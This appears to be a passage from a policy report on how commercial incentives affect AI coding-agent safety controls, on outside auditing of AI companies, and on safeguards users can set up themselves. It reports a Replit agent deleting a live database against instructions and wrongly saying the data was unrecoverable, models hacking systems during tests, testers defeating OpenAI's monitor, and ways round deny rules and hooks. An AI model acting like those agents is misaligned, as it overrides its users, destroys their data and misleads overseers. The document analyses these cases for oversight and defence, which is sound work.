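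OpenAI's reply has two weak points. The first is that the company couldn't measure the ability its argument depends on. OpenAI admits in the system card that it has no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project points out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The system card also reports that US government testers saw GPT-5.3-Codex still making progress on hard cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. Experts may have been guiding the model, so this doesn't establish autonomy, but it makes OpenAI's confidence less convincing.

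The other is that OpenAI announced its narrower reading of the rule in the same document that launched the model, when it could have amended the framework beforehand. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the original wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account, that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same view.

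OpenAI had the safer option of delaying the release until it had stronger safeguards. It already monitored its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact, and it acknowledges in the system card that this wouldn't be adequate for the formal safeguards report that such risks call for. OpenAI also plausibly gained from not waiting, since Nolan describes the model as part of an effort to regain the lead in AI coding, and a delay would have worked against that. But the reason on record is an interpretation of a rule, and no document shows that OpenAI adopted that interpretation to protect the launch date. It also isn't settled that OpenAI broke any rule, and California's Attorney General declined to confirm or deny an investigation.

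The same system card documents another decision more fully. OpenAI had hired testers to attack the monitor that blocks dangerous hacking requests, and in 1,375 hours they found six methods that defeated it on every example they were given. OpenAI wrote that these were "not blocking", meaning they were no reason to delay the release, and that it would fix the weaknesses later. Fixing them first was the obvious safer option, and OpenAI stood to gain from launching sooner. But its stated reason was that its other safeguards would limit the damage. That may have been a sound technical judgement, and an outsider can't tell how much the launch date influenced it.

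### Commitments that gave way to competition

Gallagher describes a case with a much clearer rule at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In August 2025, xAI published a policy against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater danger with a model that takes actions. The rule prescribed withholding the model, and by releasing it xAI gained a product to sell. As with OpenAI, the only reason on record is the company's interpretation of its rule.

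Anthropic's case comes closer to passing all three tests. In February 2026, the company dropped a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Gallagher reports that its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". The reason is therefore on record and refers to competition. The stricter option was the existing policy. By dropping the promise, Anthropic gained the freedom to keep developing and selling models when the old policy would have forced a halt.

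Competition could have given Anthropic a safety reason for the change as well as a commercial one, because if one careful company pauses and less careful ones continue, the pause may leave the world no safer. The statements Gallagher quotes don't distinguish between these reasons.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous capabilities. He added that he didn't believe the company had made unreasonable calls as a result. This is unusually direct testimony that a commercial incentive can put pressure on safety judgements. But research on conflicts of interest gives people reason to doubt an insider's belief that those judgements stayed reasonable.

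None of this concerns auto mode or any other feature of Claude Code. The evidence makes it more plausible that the people who set an approver's threshold face similar pressure, but it doesn't show that such pressure changed any threshold.

### What Replit changed after an accident

Replit sells a coding agent to people who may have little or no programming experience. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, was using it to build an application and had told it not to make further changes without his permission. The agent deleted his live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told Lemkin the data couldn't be recovered, but he restored it.

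Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones. It also promised simpler recovery from backups and a mode that would let the agent plan and discuss changes without making them.

A safer option existed, since programmers had been keeping test and live databases apart for decades. Replit may have gained from leaving out this separation, because its appeal was that a beginner could get an application running quickly, and a second database complicates that. But no public record explains why the separation wasn't there from the start. Replit may have decided against it, or may not have got round to it. The speed of the repair shows that the separation was feasible, which supports the second test but is not evidence either way on the first.

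Replit's response fits the incentive model in which a vendor becomes more careful as it bears more of the harm. Lemkin described the deletion to a large audience online, so Replit was publicly embarrassed within days. Replit might not have made the same changes if a customer with no following had lost the same data.

### Decisions that cost the vendor something

Vendors don't always prefer the looser control. Anthropic published a 17% miss rate for auto mode when nobody could have forced it to, and it stopped charging subscribers for the classifier's checks.

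Auto mode's treatment of allow rules is stronger evidence, because it overrides what many users had asked for. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 5% of active command-line users had a rule permitting any shell command, and that another 43% had rules nearly as broad. Auto mode suspends these rules, which restores checks for almost half of those users. Honouring the rules would have been easier and more popular, since each check takes time and computing power and some will block harmless work.

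Free checks and the suspension of the broadest rules also benefit the vendor commercially, because both make auto mode easier to promote as a default. These choices are evidence that the vendor doesn't always pick the weaker control, but they can't show that it is indifferent to revenue.

OpenAI has also made safety choices that could inconvenience its customers. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, which led to restrictions that some customers would notice. It also set its monitor to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible, even though this meant more false alarms. In a test on deliberately difficult cases, only 24.1% of the model responses that the monitor flagged were actually in the dangerous categories. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor will sometimes block low-risk work.

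OpenAI has also tried to make its agents less destructive. It noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across changes the user had made during a task. In training GPT-5.3-Codex, it simulated a user who made conflicting edits and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone.

Safety measures can also serve a company's interests directly. Fortune (2026) reports that in August OpenAI called for strengthening SB 53, a year after lobbying against it. The previous month, OpenAI's own models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. One expert told Fortune that stricter rules might help prevent a catastrophe and might also hinder OpenAI's competitors. A company's motives are hard to infer from its safety choices, whether those are strict or lax.

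### Evidence from TikTok and Instagram

Social media companies earn more when people spend more time on their products, and lawsuits have exposed far more of their internal records than of AI companies' records. The social media records show what evidence might look like if a company weakened a safety control for commercial reasons.

In 2023, TikTok introduced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18, who could continue past it by entering a passcode. Kentucky's attorney general sued the company in October 2024, quoting internal documents in a partly redacted complaint. The redacted passages turned out to be readable, and Kentucky Public Radio and NPR reported their contents. In TikTok's own tests, the limit reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. One project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." According to the complaint,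 TikTok measured the tool's success partly by whether media coverage of it improved public trust.

TikTok said the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. It also cited the screen-time limit as one of several protections it had introduced voluntarily.

If the quotations are representative, this case comes closer to proving that commercial interest weakened a safety control than anything known about a coding agent. TikTok had stated in writing what the tool wasn't for, had measurements showing that it barely worked, and earned money from the minutes the tool failed to save. A stricter limit was technically easy. But the evidence doesn't include a document in which someone proposes a stricter limit and someone else rejects it because of the cost. A plaintiff also selected the quotations, and they don't show the rest of the discussion.

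*Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), a report led by the former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar with university researchers and child-safety groups, tested 47 of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers. It judged 30 (64%) ineffective or no longer available. Another nine worked with limitations, and eight worked as described. Meta, which owns Instagram, said that the report misrepresented its efforts and misstated how the tools work. It also said that teenagers with the protections saw less sensitive content and had less unwanted contact.

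Taken at face value, the test doesn't show why the tools performed badly. Tools may stop working because a company wants people to use its product more, because it redesigns the rest of the product, or because nobody has the job of maintaining them. Campaigners for stricter regulation wrote the report, and whether a tool is judged "ineffective" depends on how hard the tester tries to get round it.

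TikTok's conflict of interest differs in an important way from that of a company selling a coding agent. An effective screen-time limit reduces use, so it works against TikTok's revenue. But an approver that stops an agent from deleting a database doesn't reduce the customer's demand for coding, and may even increase it. The approver hurts the vendor's revenue mainly through its mistakes and delays.

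Anthropic's customers also differ from a social network's. Advertisers provide most of a social network's revenue, and the teenagers who use it can't negotiate over its safety features. Many of Anthropic's customers are businesses that have security staff, pay for the product, and lose money when it damages their systems. They therefore have a reason to demand better controls and some ability to do so. The people most like the teenagers are third parties, such as a patient whose hospital records an AI agent leaks.

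### Ordinary engineering, user demand and slow drift

Commercial motives are hard to separate from engineering trade-offs, the usual alternative explanation. Around the start of June 2026, Anthropic made auto mode's classifier faster by having it reason less about routine actions. According to the changelog, this reduced delays and made the classifier less likely to block an action because it couldn't reach a decision. Anthropic recorded a reason for the change and gave up a more thorough option while gaining speed that customers would value. But the change may have done no harm, because routine actions may not need much reasoning. Anthropic didn't publish the classifier's miss rate before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell whether the control got weaker.

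An engineer who writes "too slow" in a ticket may be thinking only of users' patience, but would write the same words if a manager had asked for a faster product to increase sales. Even a leaked record is therefore limited evidence of a commercial motive unless it mentions money or competitors.

Users' demand for fewer prompts explains a good deal of why vendors loosen controls. According to Anthropic, the share of Claude Code users who had written an allow rule for shell commands was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Those users chose to write the rules. A vendor that loosens a control in response is giving customers what they want, which can be right if the control mostly stopped harmless work. But a vendor usually serves its commercial interest by giving customers what they want, so the two explanations overlap. The vendor can also encourage the demand. In April,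 Anthropic added a command that looks through a user's past sessions and proposes allow rules for common read-only actions. Such actions are fairly low in risk, and the user still has to accept the rules.

A control can also weaken gradually without anyone deciding that it should. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied methods from fields such as aviation safety to a model, built from public documents, of a typical AI company that uses coding agents internally. In those documents they found a named authority that could expand an agent's deployment but none that could restrict it, and no named owner for the policies that the access controls, command lists and sandboxes enforce. Code reviewers examine each change separately, so a long series of reasonable exceptions could add up to a weak control that no reviewer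 approved as a whole.

The study can't show that this has happened, because Carlucci and colleagues modelled a generic company and note that the missing owners may exist without appearing in public documents. The mechanism matters because none of the three tests would detect it. Commercial pressure could have influenced each small exception without anyone deciding to weaken the control, so there would be no record of such a decision.

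Auto mode's history fits some of this pattern, since Anthropic made the mode easier to enter in three steps. According to the company's changelog, from 16 April users no longer needed a special start-up option to enable it, and from 27 May they no longer had to give explicit consent. In August it became the default on several plans. The changelog gives no reasons for the first two changes. Over the same period, Anthropic made the controls inside auto mode stricter. On 8 May it added hard denies that users can customise, and on 28 May it improved the detection of data leaks. Anthropic may have eased access partly because it had grown more confident in a better classifier.

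Running the same dangerous and harmless actions through every major version of the control would show whether it got stronger or weaker overall. A steady rise in the share of dangerous actions it missed would reveal gradual weakening, even if nobody had decided to allow it. A changelog isn't enough because it lists changes without measuring their combined effect.

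## Can outside auditors correct the conflict when the company pays them?

An outside auditor could run the same dangerous and harmless actions through every version of a control and publish the results. Normally, though, the vendor would choose and pay the auditor. In a large experiment in India, auditors chosen and paid by the factories they inspected routinely passed plants that broke pollution limits. Auditors reported far more honestly when someone else chose them, paid them and checked their readings. AI companies have started to allow outside reviews, but they still choose the reviewers and control part of what the public may read.

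### What an audit adds to a commissioned test

Accountants separate the roles in an audit more carefully than AI companies usually do. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, by the AI auditing firm BABL AI, describes five roles in ISAE 3000, an international standard for examining things other than financial accounts. One party is responsible for the subject, another measures it, and another commissions the work. A practitioner examines the result and gives an opinion, and an audience relies on that opinion. Anthropic filled the first three of these roles when it studied flagged sessions for its August article, and it published no practitioner's opinion on its measurements.

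ISAE 3000 allows the responsible party to commission the work, and companies routinely pay for audits of their own accounts, so calling something an audit doesn't resolve the conflict of interest that payment creates. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines an AI audit by what the auditor does, which is to verify a company's safety claims and judge its practices against standards, with "deep, secure access to non-public information".

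| | Commissioned test | Well-designed audit |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The vendor names the feature and the type of risk | The auditor decides which claims to check and can add others |
| Access | The product, sometimes with technical help | The product, internal records and staff |
| Payment | The vendor picks the tester and agrees the fee | Often the same, unless a regulator or a common fund does it |
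| Publication | The vendor usually decides what appears | The auditor reports to people outside the company and can publish unwelcome results |
| After an update | The old result stays in circulation | The auditor retests or withdraws the finding |

Trajectory Labs tested auto mode against prompt injection, which is only one of the ways it can fail. An auditor with control of the scope could also have tested ambiguous requests, where Ji and colleagues had already found a very high miss rate, and counted how often auto mode blocked actions needlessly.

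Access to Anthropic's data would help just as much. Outsiders don't know how many different commands Anthropic's paid testers saw, how many harmful sessions occur per 1,000 in each mode, or how often people leave auto mode after a needless block. Anthropic either has these numbers or could work them out, and an auditor could insist on seeing them.

Preparing for an outside review can also expose problems before the review begins. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed some transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff found them in August while preparing material METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had requested. Anthropic then widened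 the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. METR didn't detect the fourth incident itself, but without its request the incident might have stayed hidden for longer.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires many polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants used to choose and pay these auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the regulator over two years and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

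They took 473 plants and put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules. The other 240 carried on as before. The new rules made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so a plant couldn't shop for a lenient one.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, fixed in advance and high enough to cover proper measurements.
3. Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and measured the same pollutants again. Auditors knew that these "back-checks" would happen but not where.
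4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

Engineers also took new measurements at plants under the old rules, which let the researchers compare auditors' reports with actual emissions in both groups. Under those rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), but the true figure was 59%. A suspiciously large number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

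Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. That makes it hard to blame the false reports on a few bad firms. It also counts against the idea that concern for reputation is enough to keep an auditor honest, since these firms had reputations to protect and their clients were paying for a passing result.

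The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of payment, because it made several changes at once. Some auditors under the old rules may have invented readings because the fee was too low to cover real ones. If so, a higher fee from the same client might have helped a little. The fall in emissions also depended on the regulator, which could punish the worst offenders once it had accurate reports.

### Moving the design to software that changes weekly

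Random assignment and back-checks both reduce an auditor's incentive to pass a client that should fail. Suppose an auditor expects to lose $200,000 of future work by failing a client. If a back-check would expose a false pass 5% of the time, the auditor's loss from exposure must exceed $4 million to outweigh the lost work. If the chance of exposure is 20%, the loss must exceed only $1 million. Random assignment reduces the $200,000 itself, because the client no longer decides who gets next year's work.

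Back-checks should be easier with software than with chimneys. A second laboratory can rerun the first one's cases overnight for little more than the cost of the computing. The results won't match exactly because, as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out, the same input to an AI system can produce different outputs if the version or settings change, or by chance. The second laboratory would have to run each case several times and compare rates. It would also need the version the first one tested, which the vendor would have to keep available. This matters for auto mode because some of its reviews happen on Anthropic's servers, where a user can't keep an old version.

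Auditors can be paid for accuracy only if someone knows the right answer. This is feasible for planted actions that are plainly dangerous, such as deleting a live database nobody mentioned. It works less well for ambiguous requests, because competent people can disagree about what the user authorised. Auditors of automated approvers have no standard as definite as a numerical emissions limit.

An annual audit would be out of date almost at once. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, that findings lapse when those conditions change, and that automatic monitoring run between the deeper reviews. For an approver, that could mean a standard set of tests for each release and a full audit once a year or after a major redesign.

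An auditor comparing separate samples would need to test each version on about 680 dangerous actions to have an 80% chance of noticing that the miss rate had risen from 10% to 15%. Using the same actions on both versions would reduce that number, but a vendor that learned what they were could fix only the misses on those actions. The auditor would therefore need a large, secret collection of actions and would have to replace part of it regularly.

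Someone also has to run the central pool. In Gujarat, the plants had no say over it. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* suggests that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own safety body, would bring together its founding members and supply the first money. Pooling would make an auditor less dependent on any one company. But if the companies also ran the fund, they would together control the auditors' income, and auditors would have reason to avoid upsetting the industry as a whole.

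### Rules that auditors have proposed for themselves

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes requiring auditors to disclose their financial ties and work on standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for easier terms. It recommends a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the AI industry, in either direction. It calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. It also proposes a body to oversee auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, like the board the United States set up for accountants after Enron collapsed.

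The same paper grades audits on four levels, according to how much confidence they justify. At the lowest level, which it describes as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, so every audit of an AI company still involves some trust in the company's honesty.

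The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has written a set of minimum conditions called AEF-1, which covers evaluators' independence, fees and disclosure. A small evaluator can cite this shared standard when a large customer asks for more control, but the customer can still hire an evaluator that ignores it.

Auditors have a stake in these proposals too. The lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing* works for AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, and other contributors came from METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business. Their organisations could gain work or influence if audits became standard. This doesn't justify rejecting their rules, most of which would restrict auditors, but it is a reason to use the Gujarat experiment as evidence that audits can work.

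The companies' own industry group, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), uses looser language, saying that outside assessments "may help" to build confidence "in appropriate contexts". Under that wording, the developer decides which contexts are appropriate.

### What METR could see, and what readers could not

METR avoids the payment problem more completely than a commercial auditor could. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, it is funded by donations and takes no money for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Its work for the public therefore shows which obstacles remain when the vendor doesn't pay.

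In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, or acting against their makers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe the review as fairly light and based entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

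Anthropic had the right to veto the review or black out parts of it, and did neither. METR made small changes after hearing from Anthropic but kept its conclusions. The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who reads a company's internal evidence can therefore rate its safeguards lower than someone who sees only the public evidence. The finding doesn't show that Anthropic's figures for auto mode are too favorable, because it concerned the monitoring of Anthropic's own use of its models.

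METR then got much more access, studying internal data and interviewing staff over about 11 weeks to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But it could explain much less, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, which would increase the danger that worried METR.

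That is a reasonable defence for research methods. It would be much weaker for an approver's error rates, because a rival can't work out how to build anything from a miss rate. Attackers might learn something from a list of the exact commands that got through, but an auditor could publish the totals and keep the list private.

METR has also published conclusions unfavorable to Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but said Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Reviewers who simply approved whatever the company wrote would probably not have published either review.

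Since October, six METR staff have worked at Anthropic with company hardware, office space and access much like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Under the new terms, Anthropic can no longer veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted content.

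Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. The ban on customer data would matter a lot in an audit of auto mode, because most of the evidence about its misses is in customers' sessions. METR probably couldn't recount the flagged sessions from Anthropic's August article unless the company made an exception or removed identifying details first.

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish, so their work is closer to a commissioned test than to an audit. Readers will need to know an evaluator's level to interpret a favourable result, or the absence of any result.

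None of these reviews measured auto mode's error rates for customers. METR has done related work on the systems companies use to monitor their own agents. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system in March, and another spent three weeks on OpenAI's in October with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found new vulnerabilities in both systems, which is some evidence that a few skilled people with inside access can quickly find faults in this kind of control.

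### Can METR say no?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't be a meaningful check because it is too close to the company, too small, and dependent on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared building that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that under the independence rules for accountants, METR would probably have to recuse itself.

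The published criticism is evidence against the claim that METR has been captured, but Anthropic still has power over METR. Anthropic invited METR and could ask it to leave, while Gujarat's plants had no such choice about their auditors. An evaluator that can be dismissed may choose carefully which disputes to raise, even if everything it writes is true. If Anthropic ended the arrangement after a harsh report, the public would notice, which gives METR some protection that an obscure contractor wouldn't have.

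Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs puts the argument about size more bluntly in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He compares the six with the teams of examiners stationed at large banks. He is probably right about auditing a whole company, but six people could thoroughly test an approver, which has a defined set of inputs and only two main kinds of error to count.

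Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Auditors therefore have few standards to apply, and more staff wouldn't solve that. This problem is also less serious for approvers. People disagree about borderline commands, but auditors can use ordinary methods to measure an approver's miss rate on a published type of task.

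### What the makers of agents publish

For most widely used AI agents, there is no public record of an outside test whose independence could be questioned. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 of these agents up to the end of 2025. It found no internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. It documented outside testing for only three: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex.

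Some of the other companies may have run tests they didn't disclose, since the researchers relied on public sources and a little correspondence. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety categories they checked. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore attract scrutiny partly because they publish enough to scrutinise, and a buyer who switches to a less criticised product might be choosing one that nobody has measured.

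Security certificates are far more common than tests. Staufer and colleagues found at least one compliance standard documented for 25 of the 30 agents. A typical example is SOC 2, an accounting firm's report on a company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. The report can show that a vendor restricts which employees can open customer files, but the accounting firm needn't test whether the vendor's agent will delete those files when asked to tidy up.

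HubSpot, a maker of business software, lists SOC 2 among the certifications for its Breeze agents. It also had an outside firm try to break into the product, but published neither the method nor the results. The certificates are useful for the risks they cover, and a vendor with sloppy internal security would be a bad choice however little its safety controls missed. A buyer who wants to know how the agent behaves has to ask for a separate test.

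### Repeat business, shares and rival products

Auditors who depend on repeat business have a reason to please the client, and this pressure is stronger in AI because there are so few large clients. A firm that audits 200 factories can lose one and stay in business, but a laboratory with two big AI companies as customers may not survive losing either. Fixed terms of several years would help, as would requiring vendors to explain publicly why they dismissed an auditor, but taking the choice of auditor away from the vendor would go further.

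The people best qualified to audit AI companies have often worked for them, and some will own their shares. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate. Applied strictly, that rule shrinks an already small pool of experts. It also needs a reasonable limit, or it will exclude anyone whose pension fund holds a small stake in the company.

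An audit of an approver could draw on a wider group, because judging whether a command went beyond what the user asked requires a good programmer but not experience training large AI models. An auditing firm could leave most of the work to engineers with no connection to the AI industry and bring in specialists where needed, with their holdings disclosed.

Security companies have the opposite bias from commissioned testers. They gain attention and customers by finding alarming flaws, and many, like Adversa AI, sell protection against them. Krell's objection to a six-person audit also came from a security company. Security companies' claims that a flaw exists deserve less suspicion than their claims that the attack is common in practice or that customers need to buy something, because anyone with the right version of the software can repeat an attack and see whether it works.

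Vendors can pay outsiders for each flaw they find, an arrangement known as a bug bounty. This reverses the usual incentive, because the tester earns nothing for finding no flaws. Eighteen of the 30 agents in the Index had a programme for reporting vulnerabilities, and some such programmes offer bounties. But the vendor still decides what counts as a flaw. A researcher who gets past an automated approver may receive nothing if the company replies that the feature is working as designed, as Anthropic reportedly told Johann Rehberger.

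### When the law requires an audit

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires audits of certain automated tools that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias by sex, race and ethnicity within the year before using it, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor can't have helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor, but the employer or vendor can still pay for the audit.

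Few employers appear to have complied. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report finding 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates on the websites of 391 employers. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. The law covers only tools that replace human judgement or weigh heavily in it, and each employer decides whether its tool qualifies. An employer can therefore avoid the audit by concluding that a person makes the real decision, and outsiders can't easily check whether that's true.

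The city did little to check either. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the law's enforcement through mid-2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. It reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about these tools to the city's helpline never reached the right department.

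New York's independence rules were stricter than anything AI companies have accepted for coding agents, but they had little effect because employers could decide that the law didn't apply to them. The law also doesn't require employers to stop using a tool that does badly in an audit. In Gujarat, by contrast, the regulator knew which plants it supervised, received every report and could act on it.

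Reuters reported on 3 December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six American AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place.

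Anthropic describes the pledge as a commitment to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". That wording doesn't define independence or specify who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see and publish, or whether the work must cover products such as coding agents. Auditors and evaluators also do different jobs, since an evaluator may run one narrow test while an auditor would examine the company's claims as a whole. Anthropic could plausibly meet the deadline with its existing METR arrangement, and OpenAI with something similar, without any outsider measuring how often auto mode or Auto-review lets a dangerous action through.

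## How much protection can users build for themselves?

Users can prevent much of the worst damage without knowing an approver's miss rate, by removing the access that dangerous actions need. An agent without the password to a live database can't delete the database, however poor the vendor's classifier is. But the safeguards that depend least on the vendor usually take the most skill to set up, and many users have already loosened the simpler ones.

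### Six safeguards, from most to least dependent on the vendor

| Safeguard | What enforces it | What it stops | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules file (written instructions that the agent reads) | Nothing except the model's willingness to follow it | Mistakes by an agent that reads the rules as intended | An agent that misreads or ignores them |
| Allow and deny rules | The vendor's tool | Commands written in the form the rule describes | The same action written another way |
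| Hook | The user's program, if the vendor's tool runs it | Whatever the program recognises as dangerous | Actions the tool never sends to the program |
| Sandbox or container | The operating system | Access to anything outside the boundary | Damage inside the boundary |
| Network limits and restricted passwords | A firewall or proxy, and the service the agent connects to | Connections to unlisted addresses, and actions the account has no right to take | Misuse of permitted addresses and rights |
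| Backups | Storage that the agent can't reach | Permanent loss of data | Leaks, and the loss of recent work |

### A developer with a production database

Suppose a developer runs an online shop and keeps the password for its live database in a settings file in the project folder. The developer asks Claude Code to clear out old test orders. The agent gets the date range wrong and is about to delete a year of real orders.

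The developer has written in a rules file that the agent must never change the live database. The agent will probably obey if it identifies the database as live, but if it doesn't, nothing stops it from making changes. Anthropic says such instructions shape what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows.

A deny rule on "psql", a common command for working with databases, is firmer because Claude Code enforces it. But the agent can write a short Python program that connects to the database itself, and the rule doesn't match "python cleanup.py". Anthropic warns that a rule of this kind "isn't a security boundary around the program". Similarly, a rule against reading the settings file covers Claude's own file tools and familiar commands but not a Python program that opens the file. The developer could deny the agent the whole shell tool, but then it couldn't run tests either.

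Next, the developer writes a hook that blocks any command containing the database's address. The hook doesn't stop the script, because the command is still only "python cleanup.py" and the address is in the settings file. A hook that checks the text of commands has the same weakness as the deny rule, so using both helps less than it seems to. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* includes an example hook that searches for "rm -rf", which deletes a folder and everything in it. The hook would miss "rm -fr", which does the same thing.

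In a sandbox, the operating system applies the limits to every program a command starts, however the agent writes the command. If the database's address isn't on the permitted list, the connection fails unless the address is approved. In auto mode, the classifier makes that decision, so the developer is relying on Anthropic's model again. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes a setting for administrators that blocks unlisted addresses outright.

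The sandbox has other defaults that the developer should change. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. The agent can also ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, subject to the usual permission checks. Sandboxed commands can read nearly every file on the computer, including the one with the password.

Claude Code's sandbox also covers only shell commands. If the developer connected the agent to the database through a separate add-on program, Anthropic says that program runs directly on the computer, outside the sandbox. Running all of Claude Code inside a container, which isolates it from the rest of the machine, would put the add-on under the same limits.

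The developer can avoid most of these problems by replacing the password with one for an account that can only read. The database then rejects the deletion, whichever program sends the command. The agent could still read customers' details and send them to a permitted address, so an account on a copy of the database filled with invented customers would be safer.

If everything else fails, the developer can restore a backup. With hourly backups, a shop that takes 50 orders an hour would lose about 50 orders at most. The developer has to store the backups where the agent's passwords don't work, or they can be lost along with the database, as PocketOS's were. Restoring a backup also can't undo the leak of a customer list.

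### Written rules against an enforced gate

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested whether a one-page rules file works as a security control. Four coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, worked on small programming projects with no rules file, a 278-word rules file, or a neutral file of about the same length. Dhuri switched off the vendors' permission prompts so they wouldn't affect the result.

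Three of the agents were also put in situations that could lead them to overstep. In one case, the permitted route to a service was closed to the agent, while a forbidden route would have worked. In others, the agent found a password that gave too much access near a destructive command, or read planted instructions to send its own password elsewhere. Dhuri placed a gate in front of the service, a simple filter that blocked a fixed list of requests without using an AI model.

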